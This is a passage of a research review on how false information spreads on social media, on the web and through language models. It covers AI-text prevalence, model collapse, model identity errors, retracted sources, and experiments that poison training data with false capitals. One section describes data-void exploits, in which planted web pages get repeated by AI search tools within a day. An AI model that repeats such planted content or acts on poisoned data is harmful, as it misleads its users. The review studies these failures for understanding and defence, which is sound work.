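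The team found the cascades by searching for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, and used the sites' verdicts to label each rumour true, false or mixed. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false-rumour cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The odds that someone would retweet a false rumour were 70% higher than for a true one, after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them.

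Bots sped up true and false rumours about equally, so they did not explain the difference. False rumours differed more from what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that people like to share what is new, but they do not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

In this study, "truth" means rumours that someone thought worth checking and that turned out to be true, which would rarely include ordinary accurate reporting. To test whether this selection affected the results, the team had three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The results were nearly identical, but these cascades were also rumours. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true ones got more shares per rumour. Vosoughi and colleagues discount this finding because the study was smaller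 and ended before false news became more common.

Their summary, that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth", presents several related measurements as separate findings. A cascade that reaches more people will usually also have longer chains of retweets and more people at each step. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared true and false cascades of the same size. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* explains that, for example, a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but if both reach 100, they spread in much the same pattern. Cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed from each other when they were the same size.

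Researchers also have to infer the shape of a cascade, because Twitter's data attribute every retweet to the original tweet, even if the user saw it through someone else. Vosoughi and colleagues used a method that assumes people retweet only from accounts they follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt over 40,000 of the cascades using different assumptions. For cascades of about 100 users or more, the new chains shared on average less than a fifth of their links with the original reconstructions.

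The finding that false rumours spread more readily from person to person, and so reached more people, still holds. It doesn't depend on how researchers reconstruct the retweet chains, because the number of people who retweeted something is known. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that falsehood travels in a distinctive pattern. Ugander concludes that platforms would gain little by flagging stories with long retweet chains, since this would slow true and false news equally. He favours prompts that ask people to consider a story's accuracy before sharing it.

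Corrections may spread less well than the claims they correct. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found that users tweeting about the 2017 French presidential election shared each false story 27.3 times on average and each debunking 7.12 times, though the count may have missed debunkings by newspapers other than *Le Monde*. False stories were also rare, with 4,888 shares among 60 million tweets, which is about 0.008% and not the 0.081% given in the paper.

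## Measurements of the web: machine-written text and factual accuracy

Language models now write some of the web pages that people read and that later models learn from. If this text contains more false claims than human writing, the web should become less accurate as machine-written text spreads. Researchers have measured the amount of machine-written text fairly well, but accuracy only roughly. None of them looked at claims about AI separately, so this evidence applies to errors about AI only by analogy.

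### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives dated January 2019 to August 2026. They ranked the domains in each archive by PageRank, which gives a site a high score when many well-linked sites link to it, and divided the ranking into six tiers. They sampled domains from every tier because a simple random sample would have included few pages from the most central one, which has only about 900 domains. Within each sampled domain, they picked pages at random. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and weighted the results to represent all remaining pages.

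Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. The team's main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from 2019 to 2021. Hardly any web text came from language models then, so nearly all of these were false alarms. On one benchmark of AI-written English text, the detector caught only 72%. With these two error rates, the flagged share f depends on the true share p as follows:

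f = 0.72p + 0.045(1 − p)

If the detector flagged 25% of pages, for example, the true share would be about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a model based on the same idea, but added a second detector for English pages and let the error rates vary with features such as a page's language.

An estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least central, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. These figures can include articles that a person wrote and a chatbot polished.

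The overall estimate is less certain than its 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. When a detector flags more pages from recent years, the cause could be more AI text or more false alarms. The team assumed that the false-alarm rate changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. In a small pilot, they let the rate drift gradually instead, and the estimate for the end of the period was between 9% and 22%. The pilot data could not show which assumption was better. In the gradual version, the share of AI text fell towards the end, so the finding of faster growth since 2025 also depends on assuming a single change in the false-alarm rate.

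### Why 24% and 35% do not conflict

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure for an earlier date: about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled sites that the Internet Archive first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. They took one page per site, kept only English text and ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph. They did not correct for the detector's errors.

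Their 35% describes new English-language sites, while the 24% covers old and new pages in all languages. Visokay and colleagues also found AI text on 32.8% of English pages in August 2026, after growth of 10.8 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, the share would have been about 19% in May 2025, compared with 35% of new English sites. This gap is expected because most old pages date from before ChatGPT.

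*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), shows the same gap within a single sample. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages archived in July 2026, but on 35% of those published after ChatGPT's release. According to the study's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the 35% figure covers only dated pages and may not hold for the rest.

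Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the 32.8%, since both figures describe English pages in Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 and both teams used Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues note that they excluded pages with little text, and they calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range. The rest of the gap may come from how the teams set up the detector. Pew's version flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues.

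### Factual accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become less accurate. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each page. Fifty paid annotators then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, disputed between sources or impossible to settle. Each month's error rate was the share of its claims marked as refuted.

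The error rate did not rise significantly as AI text spread. Errors tended to be slightly rarer in months with more AI text, but this could be due to chance (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27).

This is weak evidence that accuracy held up, because the test could have detected only a large change. With 33 monthly data points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true correlation would have to be about 0.47.

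A rough calculation shows how large a rise in false claims the study was likely to detect. Each annotator checked claims from five articles, so the study collected at most 1,250 judgements, or about 38 a month. Suppose that 10% of claims on human-written pages are false, and that AI text rose steadily from nothing to 35% of new sites. With so few judgements, chance alone would typically shift the measured monthly error rate by about five percentage points. For the correlation to reach 0.47 despite this noise, about 35% of claims on AI-written pages would have to be false. The error rate across all new sites would then nearly double, from 10% to about 19%. A rise from 10% to 12% would matter a great deal across the whole web, but this study would probably have missed it.

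The scoring could also hide errors. If a model invents a detail that no source mentions, annotators will find nothing to refute it and will probably mark it as impossible to settle. Comparing AI-written pages directly with human-written ones would have been more sensitive than comparing months. Dolezal and colleagues report such a comparison for variety and tone, but not for accuracy.

The study also surveyed 303 American adults, and about three quarters agreed that they were running into false information more often as AI content spread. (The paper gives 75.1% agreeing, 14.3% neutral and 20.6% disagreeing. These add up to 110%, so at least one figure is wrong.) The study neither confirms nor refutes that impression. References to papers that do not exist have become more common in research, but nobody has shown a similar rise in false claims across the web.

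Neither web study isolates claims about AI. Visokay and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and Dolezal and colleagues did not sort their claims by subject. A random set of 1,250 claims would probably include too few about AI to give a useful error rate.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A nonsense phrase from microscopy partly shows how a single error spreads, which averages like these can't show. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. On one page, "vegetative" is in the left column, directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that ignored the gap between the columns would join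 the words.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found this misreading in two digitised papers from the 1950s. They also found a second possible origin, a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, from Farsi, in which the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. "Vegetative electron microscopy" appears in several papers by Iranian scientists, including two from 2017 and 2019 that used it in English captions and abstracts.

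The team tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software joined words from two columns | The words stand opposite each other, and Snoswell and colleagues print excerpts from the scans | Shown, though Magazinov had offered it as a guess |
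| A translation error put the phrase in the 2017 and 2019 papers | The two Farsi words look almost the same | Inferred |
| GPT-3 learned the phrase from Common Crawl | Models trained on different data gave different completions | Inferred |
| Later models also contain the phrase | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reproduced the error | Shown |
| Models put the phrase into new papers | It became more frequent in the 2020s | Inferred |

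The article's headline says the team traced the phrase to "a glitch in AI training data", but the text calls Common Crawl only the "most likely vector". GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2 and can memorise more, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of Common Crawl. If Common Crawl was the source, GPT-3 could have learned the phrase from the scans, the Iranian papers or both.

The least certain step is that chatbots put the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" into papers. They cannot explain the papers from 2017 and 2019, which came out before GPT-3. Later authors may have used a chatbot, but they may also have copied an earlier paper or made the same translation mistake. Retraction Watch reports that the phrase is a suspected sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale. By April 2025 it appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar. Elsevier at first defended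 one of them, saying the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and later issued a correction.

Researchers could trace this error because hardly anyone would write the phrase independently. A wrong date in the history of AI would be much harder to trace, since many people could make the same mistake on their own.

### Model collapse

If models learn from web text that earlier models wrote, their mistakes could in principle build up with each generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called the resulting decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare content disappears first, and later the output can become narrow and look little like the original data.

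The basic cause is sampling. Suppose a new model is trained on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one, and a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000 on average. The chance that the fact is missing from the sample is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%. If the new model can only reproduce facts in its sample, a missing fact is lost permanently. Shumailov and colleagues show that, in this simple setting, repeating this process eventually produces a model that gives the same output every time.

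They also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. Each generation trained on text the previous one had written. The models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text when later generations trained on none of the original, but the decline was only minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it.

Critics replied that old pages stay on the web when a new model comes out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that adding synthetic text to the existing data, instead of replacing it, prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *Position* (2025) adds that the human share of the text does not have to stay above a fixed level. If every generation adds as much text as there was at the start, human text makes up only 10% of the total after nine generations and keeps shrinking, but the model's error stays within a limit.

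*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This result and the critics' can both be right, although they appear to conflict, because they address different questions. The paper compares a mixed dataset with an all-human one of the same size, whereas the critics ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Training on synthetic text could make a model somewhat worse without causing errors to grow indefinitely.

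According to *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), keeping the human text can prevent collapse for models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but some models collapse severely anyway. In a small experiment, *SIGMA* (2026) restarted training from the same base model in every generation, so only the synthetic text carried over. The output drifted only mildly over 50 generations.

### Less variety or more falsehood

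Most of this theory concerns variety rather than accuracy. A model that has lost rare facts might repeat only common ones and still be accurate. It becomes less accurate if it guesses at what it has lost, or if the common version of a story is wrong. For example, if most accounts of GPT-4's CAPTCHA test leave out the researcher's help, a model that loses the rarer accounts will leave it out too.

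A false statement from a later-generation model does not by itself show that retraining caused the error. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the second model in the chain places a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. But the first model, trained only on human text, had already misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century.

The evidence that the web has lost variety is stronger than the evidence that it has lost accuracy. Dolezal and colleagues found that new pages were more alike in meaning in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). AI-written pages were also 33% more similar to each other than human-written ones, though both groups scored low on the similarity measure. A single generation of chatbots can fill the web with similar pages, so this can happen without model collapse.

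Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on varying mixes of Wikipedia text and the model's own writing, and asked it 500 factual questions on five subjects. Its accuracy fell while its answers still looked fluent and well formatted. The decline began within a few generations when the model's own writing made up all the training text, and only in later generations when it made up 25%. Training only on text about world religions slowed the loss of accuracy on that subject from 0.84 to 0.05 percentage points per generation.

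The experiment shows that at least one small model can become less accurate as well as less varied when retrained on its own output. The 25% condition is not comparable to the web's 24%, because developers choose which pages to train on, and the machine-written pages among them come from many different models, often after people have edited the text.

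## Tests of deployed models: what they get wrong about AI

Deployed models go through far more training than the small models in collapse experiments, and many can search the web. Researchers have tested deployed models on a few questions about AI, including what AI jobs pay and which model they are. The tests of web search mostly cover medicine, news and made-up subjects, so they apply to errors about AI only by analogy.

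### Pro-AI bias

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, to see whether they overrate AI. None of the models had web search, so any bias came from their training and the wording of the prompts.

In the advice test, each model gave a ranked list of five options for investing, studying, choosing a career or founding a company. The team wrote 20 questions in five wordings each, none of which mentioned AI. An AI option appeared in 75% of the lists, at an average position of 1.23, so it usually came first. Nearly every list of subjects to study or companies to found included AI, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

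Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias, because nobody can say how often a good list should include AI. Their prompts also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", and they cite other work finding that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

The team checked the models' salary estimates against US Department of Labor records for 2,004 jobs. Half of the jobs had AI titles, and the team matched them with the other half by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%.

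The team then swapped the titles within 495 matched pairs and changed nothing else. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average. In the files, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more than the jobs they were matched with. The AI title therefore made the estimates about 7% higher than the files justify (1.102/1.027 ≈ 1.073).

The files are an imperfect standard, though, because they give the prevailing wage, a typical rate for an occupation and area, which is not necessarily what the employer paid. Two matched jobs can have almost the same prevailing wage even if the AI job pays much better, so part of the apparent overestimate could reflect correct knowledge of what AI staff earn. The swap shows that the title alone changes the estimate, but not that the higher estimate is wrong.

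The education test avoids this problem because it uses official counts. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a programme had awarded in a year, given details such as its region, the institution's size and the previous year's total. They overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than matched programmes in fields such as computer science and cybersecurity (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%).

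That 28% difference can amount to very few degrees. In about a third of the 608 records the true number was zero, so the team added one to every count before taking ratios. If the models guessed four degrees for a cybersecurity programme that had awarded none, a 28% higher result for an AI programme would mean a guess of between five and six. Among programmes with a record from the year before, the difference was only 15%. Some of the bias may therefore come from programmes without such a record, where the models had little information.

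All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and education tests. Developers train on much of the same web text, so the 11 results are not independent evidence.

The title swap shows which part of the prompt raises the estimate, but not what in training made the models respond to it. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest three possible causes: web text associates AI with growth, human raters reward ambitious answers, and developers instruct models to act as AI assistants. Any of these could produce the same test results. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to change the training and measure the bias again.

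### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models also get their own name wrong. In an early study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found "identity confusion" in seven of 27 models. They also list cases that users had reported, such as Google's Gemini-Pro identifying itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin model.

Li and colleagues compared the models' other outputs, found that each model that misidentified itself had a distinct pattern, and concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than copying. The comparison is good evidence that nobody had renamed another company's model. But a model can also learn to call itself ChatGPT from web pages on which ChatGPT introduces itself, and that would be a copied error. The Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation when its model Spark sent users to an OpenAI link, saying that developers train on similar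 public data, which includes such links.

Newer models still misidentify themselves. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers (8.0%) gave the exact model. Another 141 were correct but incomplete, such as those that named only the company. The models named the wrong product from the right company in 26 answers and another company's product in 63 (25.2%). In all ten of their answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5.

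Many models gave the same kind of answer every time, so the 25.2% depends heavily on which 25 models the team chose. Yan and colleagues also questioned the models through APIs, the interfaces programmers use to connect software to them. A chatbot's maker can put the model's name into hidden instructions, so people using the ordinary apps may see fewer mistakes.

An earlier test had better results. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, correctly named their model family in 314 of 320 trials. Claude Sonnet 4 got its family right every time. Naming the family is easier than giving the exact model name, but even the right company appeared in only 75% of the answers that Yan and colleagues collected. The two teams used different prompts, so the results don't show that newer models are worse.

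A model that appears to misname itself could also be answering correctly but sold under a false label. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, checked for this by comparing models' one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Of 96 services that offered open models through the marketplace OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they claimed to provide. One service sold Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick, and the model correctly named itself Gemma 4. Such substitution seems rare, but the audit covered 13 open models and no closed ones such as Claude.

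Developers can probably reduce these errors in post-training. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and pressed models that avoided answering. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from about zero to 82%. It fell from 61% to 11% between successive versions of Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers added stronger training about identity, but didn't test this. The researchers designed their prompts to cause mistakes, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

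### Where a model's knowledge ends

A model without web search also gives outdated answers about anything that changed after its training data ended. Developers often publish a cutoff date, but a model's knowledge of the months before that date can also be unreliable.

*FinCutBench* (2026) compares models' published cutoff dates with cutoffs measured using financial knowledge. Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ends in July 2025 but its knowledge is reliable only through February 2025, which is also the measured cutoff. For Claude Haiku 5.5, all three dates are June 2026, so the dates don't have to differ.

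A gap can arise because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose that half of everything anyone will write about an event appears within h months. If the training data end m months after the event, they can include at most this share of the text:

1 − 2^(−m/h)

If h is six months, a model's training data could include 75% of the text that will eventually be written about an event that happened a year before the cutoff, but only 11% for an event that happened a month before. Six months is an assumption, and the true figure will differ by subject.

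Asking a model for its training cutoff is not a reliable way to determine it. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), models may give a date that is too early and also make up events from long after their training ended. It also found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly because different stages of training used text from different periods. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore measures models' knowledge of dated facts separately from what they claim to know.

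Information about AI can become badly outdated within a few months. A model whose knowledge ends in June 2026 could have learned the ARC-AGI-3 scores from March, but not the far higher ones from September. Benchmark scores have mostly risen, so outdated answers will tend to understate what AI can do. The same model could also overstate AI's value, as models did in the salary and education tests.

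Nobody seems to have systematically tested what models say about the current state of AI, such as which systems are most capable or which benchmarks are largely solved. Testers would need to attach a date to every correct answer and ask each question with web search on and off.

### Retracted papers in AI research tools

Web search can supply newer facts, but also retracted papers. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports the magazine's June 2025 test of four AI research tools, which used questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five. None of the tools mentioned a retraction.

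Elicit's low number doesn't prove that it screened its sources better, since a tool that cites fewer papers overall will also cite fewer retracted ones. Elicit did say that it removes papers marked as retracted in the research catalogue OpenAlex. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only five of the 21.

ChatGPT did no better when asked to judge papers directly. Mike Thelwall, Irini Katsirea and colleagues chose 217 papers that were retracted or had other known problems and asked ChatGPT to assess each 30 times. According to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*, none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received relatively high scores.

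The team also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive. A retracted paper can contain true statements, so this is not an error rate, but at least one claim that ChatGPT endorsed had been shown to be false more than ten years earlier. MIT Technology Review reports that the assessments came from ChatGPT 4o-mini, which is now an old model.

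A model or search tool can miss a retraction for several reasons. Publishers often post the notice on a separate page, and copies of the paper on other sites may have no notice. The model's training data may also predate the retraction. For example, training data that ends in March 2026 could include the meta-analysis of ChatGPT's effect on learning but not its retraction a month later.

### Answers before and after a fact check

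Full Fact tested whether publishing a correction changes chatbots' answers. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They asked it just before publishing the article and again afterwards.

Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. It does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. There were more than 39 wrong answers, because many entries in Full Fact's list cover several models. In one entry, for example, Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models mistook an AI-generated picture of Earth for a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

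Many of the errors involved mistaking real pictures or videos for AI-generated ones, or the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

Some answers improved after the articles appeared. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window gave corrected answers, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's work when they rejected a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins. Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that nobody had debunked, so some of the changes could be due to chance or other news reports. The citations are better evidence that its articles changed the answers.

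Six of the 39 errors came after publication. Five were old mistakes that persisted, and one was new. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, but then said he was not the mayor of New York. Mamdani took office in January 2026, so the claim may have come from outdated training data.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. OpenAI also said that the API differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and that links to social media posts are not the same as the pictures themselves. These objections are fair and limit what the test shows about ordinary users. But Google ran its own check only after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks may already have been online, so its result is weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered on the day a false claim appeared.

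### Data voids

A false web page can enter AI answers as quickly as a correction can. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist who reported on this in February 2026, explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he got a tip about how easy it was to manipulate AI tools. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked him first among hot dog-eating technology journalists, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the page's claims.

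The tools had searched the web; no developer had retrained a model overnight. Germain's page was probably the only one on the subject. Researchers call a subject with few or no reliable pages a data void. On an ordinary results page, a user can see that the only sources are a blog and a forum, but a chatbot turns the same sources into a fluent answer that hides how few there are.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, or 42% when the team left out the websites hardest to find. Sceptical questions reduced the share only slightly.

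The 31% includes a few answers that only listed a link. The models used or cited the planted content in 29.6% of answers and warned the reader in 26.8% of those, so roughly 22% of all answers presented the planted content without a warning.

Where a page is posted seems to affect whether AI search tools cite it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted about a made-up concept on public sites that these tools often cite. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools they tested cited the posts. When the team used its own WordPress site instead, no tool cited it within a week, even after 40 posts. Germain succeeded with a personal website, perhaps because search engines had already indexed it.

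The eight-out-of-ten result also comes from a single concept that nobody else had written about. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, points out that the team's posts on other topics mostly failed to get into the answers. This fits the idea that a planted page works best when no other pages cover its topic.

A false page in a data void can mislead AI tools without being an attack on them. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), the journalist Justin Elliott describes how AI search answers made him think he had missed something major in his reporting. The answers had drawn on the fictional website of a real company.

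Researchers disagree about how much data voids explain why chatbots repeat political propaganda. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network a third of the time. She describes data voids as part of the problem but puts more weight on saturation, since the network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Guerra and colleagues cite a study that attributes such answers to data voids rather than saturation. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which ran these tests and sells AI companies data on false claims. NewsGuard tested claims it already knew were spreading, so the one-third rate does not apply to chatbot answers in general.

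The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. A few good pages on a neglected subject could help a lot if data voids are the cause, but they would be lost among thousands of false ones if the cause is saturation.

AI news probably creates many data voids. When a company announces a model or a benchmark with a new name, the first pages about it may be the company's own announcement and some hurried summaries. A chatbot that searches in the first hours after the announcement has little else to use, even if the summaries exaggerate the result or play it down.

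### Learned errors, fetched errors and tracing tools

An error in a model's weights stays until the developer trains the model again, whereas an error that a tool fetches when someone asks a question can disappear as soon as the tool finds a better page. Web search can hide a learned error by supplying the right answer, but the error may return when the product doesn't search.

A simple way to tell whether a model learned a false answer in training or took it from a web page is to ask the same question several times with search turned off. If the model keeps giving the false answer, it has probably learned it, although it could also be a stable guess. If the answer is false only with search on, the cause is probably a fetched page. Checking the cited links is less reliable, because a tool can attach a link to something the model would have written anyway.

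Tracing tools are meant to find where a model learned an answer. OLMoTrace, made by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches the published training data of Ai2's OLMo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. Outsiders cannot trace answers from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini this way because their makers keep the training data private.

A match between a model's output and its training data shows that the words were in the data before the model produced them. For an unusual phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy", that would be strong evidence that the model copied the error. If several documents contained the phrase, the match would not show which one the model had learned it from.

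A match is weaker evidence of where a model got a claim when the sentence is ordinary. Hundreds of pages might contain "AI systems score below 1%", some of them about other tests, and a model could also have produced those words by combining pages that don't contain them. The lack of a match doesn't prove that the model invented the claim, because it may have learned it from a page that worded it differently. A tool that searches only training data will also miss a page that a chatbot fetched while answering.

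Even an exact match shows only that a document could have caused the answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to train one model with the document and another without it, then compare their answers.

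## Training experiments with false documents

To test whether false text causes false answers, researchers train one copy of a model on documents that contain an error and another copy on the same documents with the error corrected. Any consistent difference between the two copies should then come from the error. Most researchers start from a finished open model and train it a little further, because pretraining a new one costs far more.

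The false claims in these experiments concern subjects such as capital cities, bushfires and baking. None of them is a common error about AI's history. The closest is an invented theorem from 2019 about how neural networks learn, so the results apply to errors about AI only by analogy.

### False answers and false decisions

A model that gives a false answer does not necessarily act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested this on eight open models with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters. For each country they chose, they added to the training data 1,000 sentences that gave a wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models got the same sentences at the same points in training, but with the true capital.

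They first compared how probable each model found the two capitals as the end of a sentence about the country. After false training, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of these direct comparisons. Then the models took part in a guessing game, which works like this:

1. A board shows eight city cards, including the true capital, the false one and six others.
2. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each question names a different set of four. The model never sees the whole board, and nothing tells it that its answers feed into a decision.
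3. A fixed rule picks the card that best fits the seven answers.

Any two cards differ on exactly four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer cannot change the result. Berlin can beat Paris only if the answers to at least three of the four questions that separate them favour Berlin, or two if a tie-break helps. The rule never changes, so a different pick can only come from different answers.

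| Model | False capital preferred in direct comparison | False card picked (control / false training) | Right card picked (control / false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% / 5.6% | 88.7% / 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% / 4.9% | 91.4% / 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% / 6.8% | 84.7% / 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
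| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

Training on false documents raised the rate at which models picked the false card by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, far less than the direct comparisons would suggest. Some models' poor play partly explains this. Even after training on truthful documents, Qwen2.5-0.5B found the right card in only 56.5% of games. But Qwen3.5-9B played almost perfectly after truthful training, and it still picked the false card in only 2.7% of games after training on false documents.

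The difference between the models already shows in their individual answers, before the rule picks a card. On a single question that distinguished the two capitals, the falsely trained Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the answer matching the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on the truth. The rule picks the false card only when at least three of the four answers match the false capital. If the answers were independent, a rate of 42.4% would produce that result in about 21% of games (leaving out ties), close to the observed 21.3%.

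One likely reason for the gap is that the direct comparisons resemble the training sentences, while the questions about groups of cities do not. A smaller test by Tian and Rizoiu fits this explanation. When they asked a model trained on false statements only for the currency of Chile's capital, it correctly gave the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the euro. Across 231 such questions, models trained this way gave a detail about the false city in 63 answers when they named the capital first, and in one answer when they did not. A model that writes out its intermediate steps may therefore use an error that it would not use if it answered directly.

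The opposite mismatch also occurred, with models switching to the false card even where they still gave the true capital a higher probability. With only 500 false sentences per country, the two smallest models each ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the right card to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 in which the larger one did. A test that checks only which capital ranks higher would miss the effect of false training on the smaller model in these cases. After truthful training, the model rated the true capital about 100 million times as probable as the false one, measured per word fragment. After false training, the ratio was about 1.2.

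Some of the damage also looks unrelated to the falsehood. After training on false documents, Gemma-2-9B picked the right card 26.4 points less often, but the false card only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the city that best fits all of them can be a third one.

### Why the truthful control matters

The Qwen2.5-0.5B model trained on the false sentences picked the false cards in 21.3% of games. The control model picked the same cards in 6.9% of games because it played badly. Without the control, a researcher would attribute the full 21.3% to the false sentences.

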